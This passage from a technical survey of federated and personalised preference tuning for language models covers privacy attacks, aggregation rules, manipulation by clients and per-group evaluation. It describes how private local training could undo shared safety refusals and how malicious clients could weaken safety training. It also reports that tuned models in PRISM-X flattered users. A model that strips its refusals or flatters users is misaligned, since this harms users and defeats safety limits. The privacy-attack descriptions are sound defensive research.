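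Koo and colleagues trained on ten clients and tested on ten new ones, for which they only inferred $z$. FedVPA-GP's helpfulness win rate was 65.3% for the training clients and 63.2% for the new ones, while FedVPL's fell from 56.2% to 49.3%. The new clients belonged to the same two groups as the training clients, so the test does not show how either method handles a client with an unfamiliar preference.

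### Gains and the problem of scarce data

Personalisation avoids the trade-off that averaging creates between groups with different preferences. In the 60/40 example, a single model gave the smaller group its preferred response in 4% of answers, and raising that share would have meant giving the larger group its preferred response less often. Personalised models can give both groups the response they prefer.

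Clients gain more from fine-tuning when they disagree more. In the synthetic test with equal groups, fine-tuning raised FedGD's accuracy by 45 points. For the human labellers with Gemma-2B, it added 2.1 points to FedGD and 0.2 to FedAvg. These labellers judged only the quality of summaries, so their results are a poor guide to people with opposed values.

A client that trains alone may have too little data. In Kim and colleagues' test, none of the three groups of clients that trained alone averaged above 59%. However, they trained for 80 steps on batches of 16, which is about one pass over a synthetic client's 1,200 pairs, and more training might have helped. A client also needs less help from others when its base model is stronger. On the human data, FedGD led local training by 10 points with the smallest Qwen model but by 5 with Gemma-2B.

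The main reply to this objection is to share the features and adapt only the choice, and the jump from 50% to over 90% in ten steps shows that this can work. But ten steps use up to 160 labelled pairs, far more than most people would rate for a chatbot. The three comparisons in the opening example are enough only when clients differ in a single respect that is already known. Clients with fewer pairs could start with the preferences of a similar group and adapt later, though they might be assigned to the wrong group.

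### Bias and shared safety limits

A model that learns what its user likes may also learn to confirm what the user believes. Koo and colleagues warn of filter bubbles in which personalised models reinforce harmful biases. They respond that FedVPA-GP explicitly models harmlessness. But it models harmlessness as one of two preference types, so a client whose data contain only helpfulness preferences gets a vector that represents helpfulness. The main results do not separately report how harmless the model's answers are when it uses such a vector.

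A better way to address filter bubbles is to limit which preferences are personalised. Giving short answers to someone who likes them doesn't create a filter bubble, so a developer could train the private part of the model only on pairs that differ in length, tone or difficulty. This requires knowing why a client preferred a response, which ordinary preference pairs don't record. A client who always chooses the answer that agrees with their politics produces the same kind of data as a client who chooses the clearer answer.

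Private parameters also make it harder to enforce rules that should apply to everybody, such as refusing to help with a crime. In FedPDPO, the private output layer determines the final token probabilities, so local training could undo a refusal the clients learned together. The server cannot test that layer because it never sees it.

To keep common limits, clients could include a shared set of safety examples in their local training, or a separate filter could check every answer whatever the personal settings. A filter works even if local training has damaged the model's refusals, provided the client cannot remove it, which is hard to guarantee when the whole model runs on the client's own hardware. Someone also has to decide which limits are common, and clients may disagree about that as much as about anything else.

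### The cost of many variants

Storage depends heavily on which part of the model is private. With DistilGPT2, FedPDPO's private modules have about 39 million parameters, more than 100 times as many as the shared adapter, because they include the output layer, which covers a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At two bytes per parameter, a provider would need 78 terabytes to store these modules for a million clients. It would need about 0.3 terabytes for pFedDPO's rank-8 adapters and about 64 megabytes for FedVPA-GP's vectors.

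In a federation, clients can store and run their own private parts so that the provider doesn't have to. This suits a hospital with its own servers better than a phone. FedVPA-GP uses a single language model, so the provider can serve all clients from the same parameters and change only the vector.

The work of testing personalised models is harder to reduce. A developer can examine one global model thoroughly before releasing it, but not a million private variants. Giving each client a small vector $z$ doesn't solve this, because if the model accepts any $z$, every value gives another variant. The developer could test the prototypes and a sample of clients' vectors, and restrict clients to the tested range. Private output layers and adapters can't be restricted so simply, so clients would have to run the tests themselves and report the results.

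## Privacy leaks, manipulation and dissent

Even when a client keeps its data and part of the model private, it still has to send something to the server. An observer may be able to infer the data from that message. The observer could be the server's operator, an intruder or, in some designs, another client. Clients can also use these messages to influence the model, honestly or dishonestly.

### What each design discloses

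| Design | What the client or group sends | What an observer could infer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT, FedDPO, FedBis | Adapter updates | Text of the training examples, and which responses the client preferred | Published attacks for the text, inference for the preferences |
| FedBiscuit | Adapter updates and the average loss on every selector | Also the client's type of preference | Inference |
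| APPA | A score for each answer | The group's opinion on whatever the server asks | Inference |
| FedVPA-GP | Model updates, plus the mean and variance of a preference vector | Also the client's type of preference | Inference, supported by the published plots |

An adapter update can reveal a lot about a client's training data, despite its small size. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, consider a server that follows the protocol but inspects one client's gradients to recover its training text. Their attack first checks which vocabulary words fit the gradients of an adapter placed after the embedding layer. It then assembles these words into candidate sentences and checks them against the gradients of other adapters. For batches of up to 128 examples, they report scores above 99 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2,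 which measure overlap in words and word pairs with the original text.

They tested the attack on short texts, many of them sentences from film reviews, and on adapters that compress and re-expand the model's signals. They say it would not directly apply to other parameter-efficient methods, in which they include LoRA. FedAvg clients also usually send the result of many local steps rather than a single gradient, which probably makes reconstruction harder.

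*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) attacks LoRA but assumes a malicious server. The server tampers with the pretrained model and the adapters before sending them out, so that it can recover a client's data from the returned gradients. A client could partly protect itself by checking its base model against a public copy, but the adapters would still come from the server.

With preference pairs, an observer may also want to know which response the client preferred. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses a pair's DPO gradient at the start of training, so a server that already knew both responses could infer the choice from the gradient's direction. This is an inference from the formula. The choices would be harder to recover from a batch of many pairs.

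#### The finished model

In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Their attack measures how much training has changed the probabilities of the two responses in a preference pair. A large shift towards the preferred response suggests that the model was trained on that pair. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training pair above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

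For Mistral-7B tuned on pairs of Stack Exchange answers, AUROC was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. On film reviews, which the model learned more easily, AUROC was 0.56 after DPO and 0.51 after PPO. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the recorded responses, whereas in PPO the pairs affect the language model only through the reward model.

The strongest version of the attack needs a reference model, which every client in FedDPO has. Averaging over many clients might hide individual pairs better than the centralised training in this study did. FedBis should expose less through its language model because it runs DPO on server-generated answers, but its selector could still leak.

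#### Losses, scores and preference vectors

In the FedBiscuit configuration with three selectors and seven groupings, each client reports 21 average losses. The selector with the lowest loss for a client indicates which other clients that client resembles. A dishonest server might learn more. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single reported loss can reveal every label in a dataset if the attacker chooses the predictions.

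A client's total validation loss can reveal its individual preferences. For example, a selector might give response A log-odds of 1, 2 and 4 on a client's three validation records. Compared with preferring A on every record, each preference for B raises the total loss by that record's log-odds, so a rise of 5 means the client preferred B on the first and third records. This danger is hypothetical in FedBiscuit, because the server would have to know the validation records and build a selector to suit them. Wu and colleagues state that robust measures prevent other clients from inferring anything about a client's data, but that statement does not cover the server, which receives all the losses.

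APPA keeps each group's raw data local, which Srewa and colleagues describe as preserving privacy, but the scores that groups return can still disclose the opinions in those data. For example, a question might have two options and a score of one minus the difference between the model's and the group's shares for the first option. If the model assigns 100% to that option and the group's predictor estimates that 30% of members would choose it, the group returns 0.3, which is the estimated share. The server picks the questions, so it could go through an entire survey this way. Doing so could harm a group of five patients, though not a country whose survey results are already published.

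*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* reports that membership inference from its clients' scores did little better than chance. This result concerns which records a client holds, so it doesn't rule out inferring the client's preferences, which reward scores are meant to convey. The method's router could also leak information. It learns to recognise which client a prompt and answer came from, so anyone with a copy could enter a text and see whose data it most resembles.

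In FedVPA-GP, the mean and variance of a client's preference vector take up only 256 bytes. Their small size offers little protection because the vectors separate clearly by preference type in Koo and colleagues' plots. The server also sends these parameters to the clients in the next round. A curious client could run the shared encoder on invented pairs that express a particular preference, then look for the peer with the closest vector.

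### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server recover only the sum of the clients' messages. Clients add random numbers to their messages that cancel out in the total. If one client adds 40 to its value of 5 and another subtracts 40 from its value of 3, the server receives 45 and −37, which add up to the true sum, 8. FedAvg needs only a weighted sum, so FedIT, FedDPO and FedBis could all use secure aggregation.

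Summing client updates hides each one only if the sum covers enough clients. Ye and colleagues often selected only two clients per round, so either one could recover the other's update by subtracting its own contribution from the new global model.

Secure aggregation conflicts with rules that treat clients or groups differently. A server that receives only the sum of three groups' scores for an answer can't distinguish (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) from (0.7, 0.6, 0.6), because both add up to 1.9, so it can't apply the minimum rule. FedBiscuit needs each client's losses to form its clusters, FedVPA-GP needs each client's vector, and APPA's server keeps a record of every group's scores.

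APPA could avoid much of this conflict if the groups did more of the calculation. Each group could keep its own record and compute its own weight, which requires only one sum over all groups. The combined reward is the logarithm of an average that the server could compute from masked values. The server needs only the sums of the scores and of their squares to decide when to return to plain averaging. With three or four groups, however, these sums would still reveal a lot, and the server would have to trust the groups to calculate their weights correctly.

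FedBiscuit is harder to adapt. Clients could choose their own clusters and hide the choice by sending masked updates for all the selectors, with zeros for those they did not train. But the server could no longer compare individual losses to decide which clients to move out of an overfull cluster.

### The unequal cost of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record or client. Federations usually achieve it by clipping each update to a maximum length and adding random noise in proportion to that maximum.

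Clipping can weaken a minority's influence because clients that the model fits badly tend to have larger gradients. In the earlier example, where 70% of clients always prefer short answers, the two groups balance when the short answer has a 70% chance of being preferred. At that point, a minority client's gradient is 0.7 in units of $\beta$, and a majority client's is 0.3. Clipping gradients at 0.3 cuts the minority client's gradient by more than half without changing the majority client's. The groups then balance when the short answer has an 87% chance of being preferred.

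Noise also obscures the updates of small groups more than those of large ones. Suppose each clipped update has a length of 1 and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 5. The combined signal is then 16 times the noise for a change shared by 80 clients' updates, but 1.6 times the noise for a change shared by only eight.

#### Hiding the preference labels

For preferences, a client can randomise its labels before anyone else sees them. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) analyses this approach, called randomised response, which keeps each label with probability

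$$\alpha = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon + 1}$$

and otherwise flips it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, 73% of labels survive, and a group that prefers response 1 in 90% of comparisons appears to prefer it in 68%. The server knows the flipping rate and can correct for it, but needs about 11 times as many labels for the same precision. With 10,000 labels, the corrected estimate of 90% has a standard error of 1 percentage point. With 100 labels, it has a standard error of 10 points.

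This guarantee applies to one label at a time and does not cover the prompt or the responses. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that traditional private RLHF protects single items and calls for methods that protect everything a user contributes. The distinction matters for people with consistent opinions. If someone takes the same side in 21 comparisons, the majority of the randomised labels will reveal that side about 99% of the time. Dividing a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 among the 21 labels would protect the person much better, but each label would then stay unchanged only 51% of the time.

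In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply differential privacy only when training the reward model. The language model then learns from that reward model, and the privacy guarantee still holds as long as this step does not use the private preferences again. They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual error from limited data. On HH-RLHF with Gemma-2B, their method aligned the model better than existing private methods at every privacy level tested. The approach would suit FedBis, which already separates learning preferences from tuning the language model, whereas FedDPO would need protection throughout policy training.

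Chen and colleagues found that differential privacy resisted their reconstruction attack better than removing small gradients did. But it made the model so much less useful that they consider this defense impractical.

### Attackers and sincere dissenters

A client that reverses its preference labels to sabotage training sends the same update as one that sincerely holds the opposite preferences, so the update alone isn't enough to distinguish sabotage from disagreement.

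Federations can defend against sabotage with rules that resist outliers, such as taking the median of the clients' values instead of the mean. If 8 of 10 clients send +1 and 2 send −1, the mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. The median removes the influence of the two clients who sent −1, which is useful if they are attackers but excludes a fifth of the clients if they are dissenters. Discarding the two highest and two lowest values before averaging also gives 1. The median would still be 1 if four clients sent −1.

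Limiting the size of each contribution is less drastic. If the two clients sent −11 each, the mean would fall to −1.4. Clipping all values to the range from −1 to 1 brings it back to 0.6 and puts the same limit on every client's influence, whatever its motives. Two attackers can still have some effect, and the method works only if the server can stop an attacker from registering many clients.

Secure aggregation makes these defences harder to apply because it reveals only the sum of the clients' values to the server. The server cannot calculate a median from that sum. Clients can clip their own values, but the server cannot check that they did. Rules that favour badly served groups, such as MaxMin-RLHF and APPA, could give extra weight to a coordinated group that reverses its labels, because the model appears to serve that group badly.

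A server could test clients with comparisons on which almost everybody agrees, such as a clear answer against a garbled one. A client that flips every label would fail, while someone who sincerely prefers short answers should still pass. But a more careful attacker could answer the test comparisons honestly and flip only the labels that matter to it. On contested questions about values, agreeing with the majority is not evidence that a client is sincere.

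Malicious clients may also try to weaken a model's safety training, so the server should test the global model for safety independently of what clients report.

### Exaggeration and strategyproof rules

Clients with sincere preferences may also exaggerate them. Suppose three clients want a model's level of detail to be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the server uses the mean of their reports. Honest reports give 0.43. If the third client reports 1.9 instead, the mean becomes 0.8, the level it wants. The median is 0.3 in both cases, so the client gains nothing by exaggerating. The median ignores how far a value lies from the middle, which is why it removes the incentive to exaggerate and also why it erased the two dissenters.

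Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. They show that MaxMin-RLHF and Pessimistic Social Welfare are not strategyproof. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the labeller overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeller, cares about.

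They also prove that, with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof treats the choice of a policy as an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

Their alternative is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeller's reward function separately, takes the median of the estimates for every feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for estimation errors. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. The guarantee requires comparisons that cover the possible responses well. It also assumes that the policy can adjust every feature of an answer independently,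 which a language model often can't do because, for example, adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

Under the median rule, a majority can also outvote a minority with much more at stake. Suppose that six clients would gain 0.2 each from more detail and four would lose 1 each. More detail lowers the average reward by 0.28, but the median change is +0.2, so the median rule selects more detail. Adding more clients in the same proportions would not correct the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy, so their proof must rest on conditions that exclude such a population.

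Each client in a federation could estimate its own reward function locally, but the server would need the individual estimates to compute their median, and secure aggregation would hide those estimates.

In FedBiscuit, clients could misreport their losses to choose a cluster. With 30 clients in three clusters of ten, 12 coordinated clients could place six members in each of two clusters. If each selector follows the majority of its cluster, these 12 clients, 40% of the total, would control two of the three votes on every pair. Sincere clients could end up in the same clusters, so the server could not identify the manipulation from the losses alone.

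## Measuring whether each group is served

An average over clients can rise while one group gets a much worse model. Suppose a federation tunes a shared model, and the alignment score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 for a group with 80% of the people but falls from 0.60 to 0.35 for the other 20%. The average still rises, from 0.60 to 0.63.

Kim and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained a shared reward model on four groups of unequal size. After 200 rounds, the model chose correctly on 62% of test pairs overall. It was right 98% of the time for clients who preferred elementary, humorous answers and about 10% of the time for those who preferred PhD-level, serious ones.

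### What the scores measure

Separate scores for each group reveal such differences, but only if the score reflects what the group wants. Federated studies use several measures:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge win rate | How often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer | Whether the group would agree with the judge, and how much better the answer is |
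| Reward-model score | The score that a trained reward model gives the answers | Mistakes in the reward model, which the language model may exploit |
| Preference accuracy | How often a model ranks two recorded responses as the client did | The quality of the answers the model writes itself |
| Survey agreement | How close the model comes to the group's answers in an opinion survey | Whether the group likes the model's written answers |
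| Worst-group score | The lowest score of any group | The other groups, and whether a higher score was possible |
| Index of spread | How similar the groups' scores are | Whether the scores are high or low |

A win rate is easy to interpret because 50% means no improvement on the baseline. In the FedVPA-GP experiments with 100 clients, Qwen-2 trained with FedDPO won 67% of comparisons on harmlessness and 41% on helpfulness. The clients who held helpfulness data therefore got a model that lost to the baseline more often than it won, even though the average win rate was 54%.

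GPT-4o judged helpfulness in those experiments, so the results reflect its standard of a helpful answer. Two clients with different ideas of a helpful answer would get the same verdict. An AI judge's standard comes from its training, adjusted by its instructions, and may not match the group's preferences.

Telling the judge whom to imitate only partly solves the problem. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people compare four language models, then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment while playing each person. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow, and they were much more alike than the real participants. Simulated judges may therefore be good enough to compare methods on average but still fail to show which people a method serves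 badly.

Preference accuracy uses the clients' own choices instead of a judge, but response length can affect it. Zhu and colleagues compare the two responses' total log-probabilities, which fall with every additional token, so even an untuned model will tend to score well for a client who prefers short answers. The score is hard to interpret without the untuned model's score for the same client.

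#### Worst groups and indices of spread

The lowest score among many groups depends partly on chance. Kim and colleagues used 50 pairs to test accuracy for each of 34 human labellers. If the reward models had a true accuracy of 64% for every labeller, chance alone would spread the measured accuracies with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, and the lowest of the 34 would typically be about 50%, no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues report the same spread, 6.8 points, for FedGD after fine-tuning. Their results therefore give no sign that FedGD served some labellers worse than others, but 50 pairs per labeller are too few to rule out moderate differences.

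The fairness index measures only spread, so it equals 1 whenever all groups have the same score, even if that score is terrible. It also depends on whether scores are expressed as similarities or distances. If two groups have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to their target, the index is 0.98, but if the same results are expressed as distances of 0.2 and 0.4, the index is 0.90. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, calculate the index from similarities for one measure and from distances for others, so their index values aren't comparable across measures.

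### Stand-ins for clients' preferences

Good measures don't help if the simulated clients differ in the wrong way. Most experiments divide up an existing dataset and treat the parts as clients:

| Stand-in | Whose judgements a client holds | Do the clients disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits (FedDPO) | Those of many annotators, or of an AI | Not systematically |
| Labeller identities (FedBiscuit, FedGD) | One person's | Yes, but probably not much |
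| Discussion topics (FedBiscuit) | The votes of many Reddit users | Unknown, because no two clients rank the same responses |
| Helpfulness or harmlessness labels (FedVPA-GP) | Those of annotators judging one of the two qualities | On some prompts |
| Opinion surveys (APPA) | The answers of a country or demographic group | Yes, about public issues |
| Contrasting styles (FedGD) | Those of a simulated person with fixed tastes | Yes, by design |

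Random splits are the least useful for studying disagreement. The preferences in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets that Ye and colleagues split for FedDPO, come from an AI, whereas people labelled HH-RLHF (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

Clients defined by labeller identity come closest to real clients because each one is a single person. However, the summarisation labellers had agreed on a common standard, so strangers would probably disagree more.

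Results from Koo and colleagues suggest that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is mild. They varied the mix of clients and measured how FedBiscuit's single model performed. The model won 70% of harmlessness comparisons when 20% of clients held harmlessness data, and 78% when 80% did. Its helpfulness win rate rose from 44% to 51% as the share of clients with helpfulness data grew from 20% to 80%. If the two groups wanted opposite answers, changing the majority should have reversed the results. The labels conflict mainly on prompts that ask for something dangerous.

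National and demographic surveys contain real disagreement between groups, but they do not record what people want from a written answer. In their systematic evaluation, Srewa and colleagues also acknowledge that the Pew surveys may make it relatively easy to align one model with all groups, and they call for tests on data with stronger conflicts.

The synthetic styles provide such a conflict and let researchers check whether a method finds the right groups. Researchers cannot use them to learn how often real people disagree so completely, or whether real disagreements follow one or two simple contrasts.

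### Judgements from individual people

A better source is a dataset that links every judgement to the person who made it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted a language model to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations, many about personal values or controversial subjects, with 21 models. In each conversation, a participant first wrote a prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest-rated answer continued the conversation and offered two answers at each later turn.

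Researchers can use the self-descriptions to group people by country, religion or stated preference, and to check whether any of these predicts what people like. But surveys may be a poor substitute for observing people's choices. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in the survey and the qualities they credited for their choices in conversation. They caution that the conversation topic, the models or the task design may partly explain the weak correlations.

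PRISM is a limited test of disagreement. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers, and a difference in ratings may reflect the topic rather than disagreement. The answers may also have been too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that standard methods struggle to learn differences in values, such as traditional versus secular, from PRISM's candidate responses. A participant who wants an answer written from a traditional viewpoint can't express that preference if all four answers are secular. The sample also skews towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

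The ratings also yield few preference pairs per participant, at most about 45 on average, compared with 1,200 for each synthetic client in the FedGD experiments. Real users may well supply as few, which would make PRISM a realistic test of personalisation from limited data.

Researchers in federated learning do not seem to have used PRISM yet, but some have used other records of individuals. Spadea and Seneviratne gave each client the comparisons made by one Chatbot Arena user, and Fan and colleagues used the film ratings of ten MovieLens users.

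#### When the same people return

Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants came back for the PRISM-X experiment. In the meantime, the researchers had tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in two ways. One version used ordinary DPO on everybody's pairs. The other used P-DPO, which adds a vector for each user to the model's input. The vector for user $i$ is

$$e_i = V w_i,$$

where $V$ is a bank of components that all users share and $w_i$ contains the user's own weights. Training is centralised, but a federation could in principle average $V$ and the model while each client kept its $w_i$.

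Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: the original model, the pooled and personalised tuned versions, and a model whose prompt described the participant. Participants preferred both tuned versions to the other two models. The personalised version was only slightly better than the pooled one.

This evidence is unusually direct because the people whose preferences trained the models also judged them. It weighs against the idea that a model tuned on pooled preferences must disappoint a diverse population. It does not show that people mostly agree, because P-DPO may not have learned each participant's distinctive preferences from so few pairs, and tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a pooled model can adapt to the prompt, which helps when people with different preferences ask about different things. Even if the average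 gain is small, a few people with unusual tastes could gain a lot.

Even people's own ratings are an imperfect measure of whether a model serves them. The tuned models were more verbose, flattered users more and encouraged a closer relationship with them. Participants rewarded this in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn of harmful effects in the long term.

### Private preferences and deployment

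All the federated experiments described above trained on public datasets, published survey results or simulated people, rather than on private preferences from live clients. Wu and colleagues state in their ethics section that they used public data rather than private client data. Zhu and colleagues ran all their simulated clients one after another on a single graphics card.

Wu and colleagues describe how a real system could work. A language model on the user's phone would answer each question twice, the user would pick one answer, and the phone would train a selector on these choices. No published benchmark tests whether users would make enough choices, whether they would choose carefully, or whether their phones would stay available long enough.

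These experiments don't show whether anyone has deployed such a system, and a company could do so without publishing anything. According to the *PRISM-X* paper, current products usually personalise their answers by inserting information about the user into the prompt. This requires no training on preferences, federated or otherwise.

### Comparing five models for each group

To find out why a shared model serves a group badly, one has to compare it with other models that start from the same base and face the same test. For each group $g$, let

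- $U_g$ be the score of the untuned model,
- $O_g$ the score of a model trained on the group's own data,
- $C_g$ the score of a centralised model trained on all groups' data,
- $F_g$ the score of the shared federated model, and
- $P_g$ the score of a personalised model.

If $F_g$ is below $U_g$, tuning has harmed the group. If $F_g$ is below $O_g$, the group would do better on its own, and this loss has two parts:

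$$O_g - F_g = (O_g - C_g) + (C_g - F_g).$$

The gap $O_g - C_g$ measures what the group loses when a developer mixes the group's data with everyone else's. A large positive gap suggests that the group disagrees with the others. The gap $C_g - F_g$ measures what the group loses because training is federated, for example through client drift or because the server rarely selects the group's clients.

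The smaller group in the opening example fell from 0.60 to 0.35. Its other scores could reveal two very different problems:

| Model | Disagreement | Federated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Group's own data | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Centralised, pooled data | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Shared federated | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Personalised | 0.77 | 0.70 |

In the middle column, pooling lowers the group's score by 0.38 and federated training lowers it by only 0.02. A better federated algorithm would hardly help, so the clients need either separate models or a different way of weighing their interests. In the right-hand column, pooling raises the group's score, but federated training then lowers it by 0.36. Here the clients should look for a better algorithm, perhaps one with fewer local steps or more even client selection.

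The personalised model performs much better than the shared one in both columns. Comparing only these two models cannot show whether the groups disagree.

The pooled model learns from more data than the group's own model, which can raise $C_g$ even as disagreement lowers it, so a gap near zero doesn't prove that the groups agree. Training another pooled model on a mixed sample no larger than the group's own dataset would remove this advantage. Differences in task can also look like disagreement if one adapter struggles to learn several subjects. To rule this out, researchers could ask members of every group to judge the same answers to the same prompts.

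A shared model serves *no* group well only if it falls short for every group. If it scores lower for one group than that group's own model does, that is enough to show a conflict, but the other groups may still benefit greatly from the federation.

### Which comparisons the studies include

| Study | Untuned | Own data | Centralised | Shared federated | Personalised | Scores by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
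| FedDPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| FedBiscuit | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Systematic evaluation | Tuned baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Lowest score |
| APPA | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Lowest score |
| FedVPA-GP | Frozen baseline | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FedPDPO | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | By client |
| FedGD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Synthetic data only |
| PRISM-X (not federated) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Individual ratings |

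The entries for FedPDPO refer to its main comparisons. The choice of starting point matters a great deal for APPA. Srewa and colleagues first tuned the model on the most common answer to each question, which they acknowledge underserves minorities, so a gain over the tuned model may only repair harm caused by that tuning. APPA's lack of a centralised model to compare against matters less, because the server already trains the only copy of the language model, and a centralised run with the same group scores would give the same result.

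FedGD is the only federated study in the table with all five models. For its synthetic clients in unequal groups, centralised models trained on each true group scored 36 points higher than a centralised model trained on the pooled data. The shared federated model scored within half a point of the pooled model. Almost all of the loss therefore came from disagreement between the groups, as expected, since the data was designed to produce it.

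The human labellers show a different pattern. Models trained on one labeller's data scored 3.5 points below the pooled model, so pooling helped on average. The shared federated model scored 2.8 points above the pooled model, and personalisation with FedGD added 3.6. These figures come from a single run and are averages over all labellers, whose true groups are unknown. They suggest that one shared model can be useful to people who broadly agree.

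FedGD reports scores only for reward models. In PRISM-X, the people concerned judged written answers, but none came from a federated model or a model trained on a single group. Adding those two models to PRISM-X's design and reporting the results for each group would complete the comparison with real people as judges.
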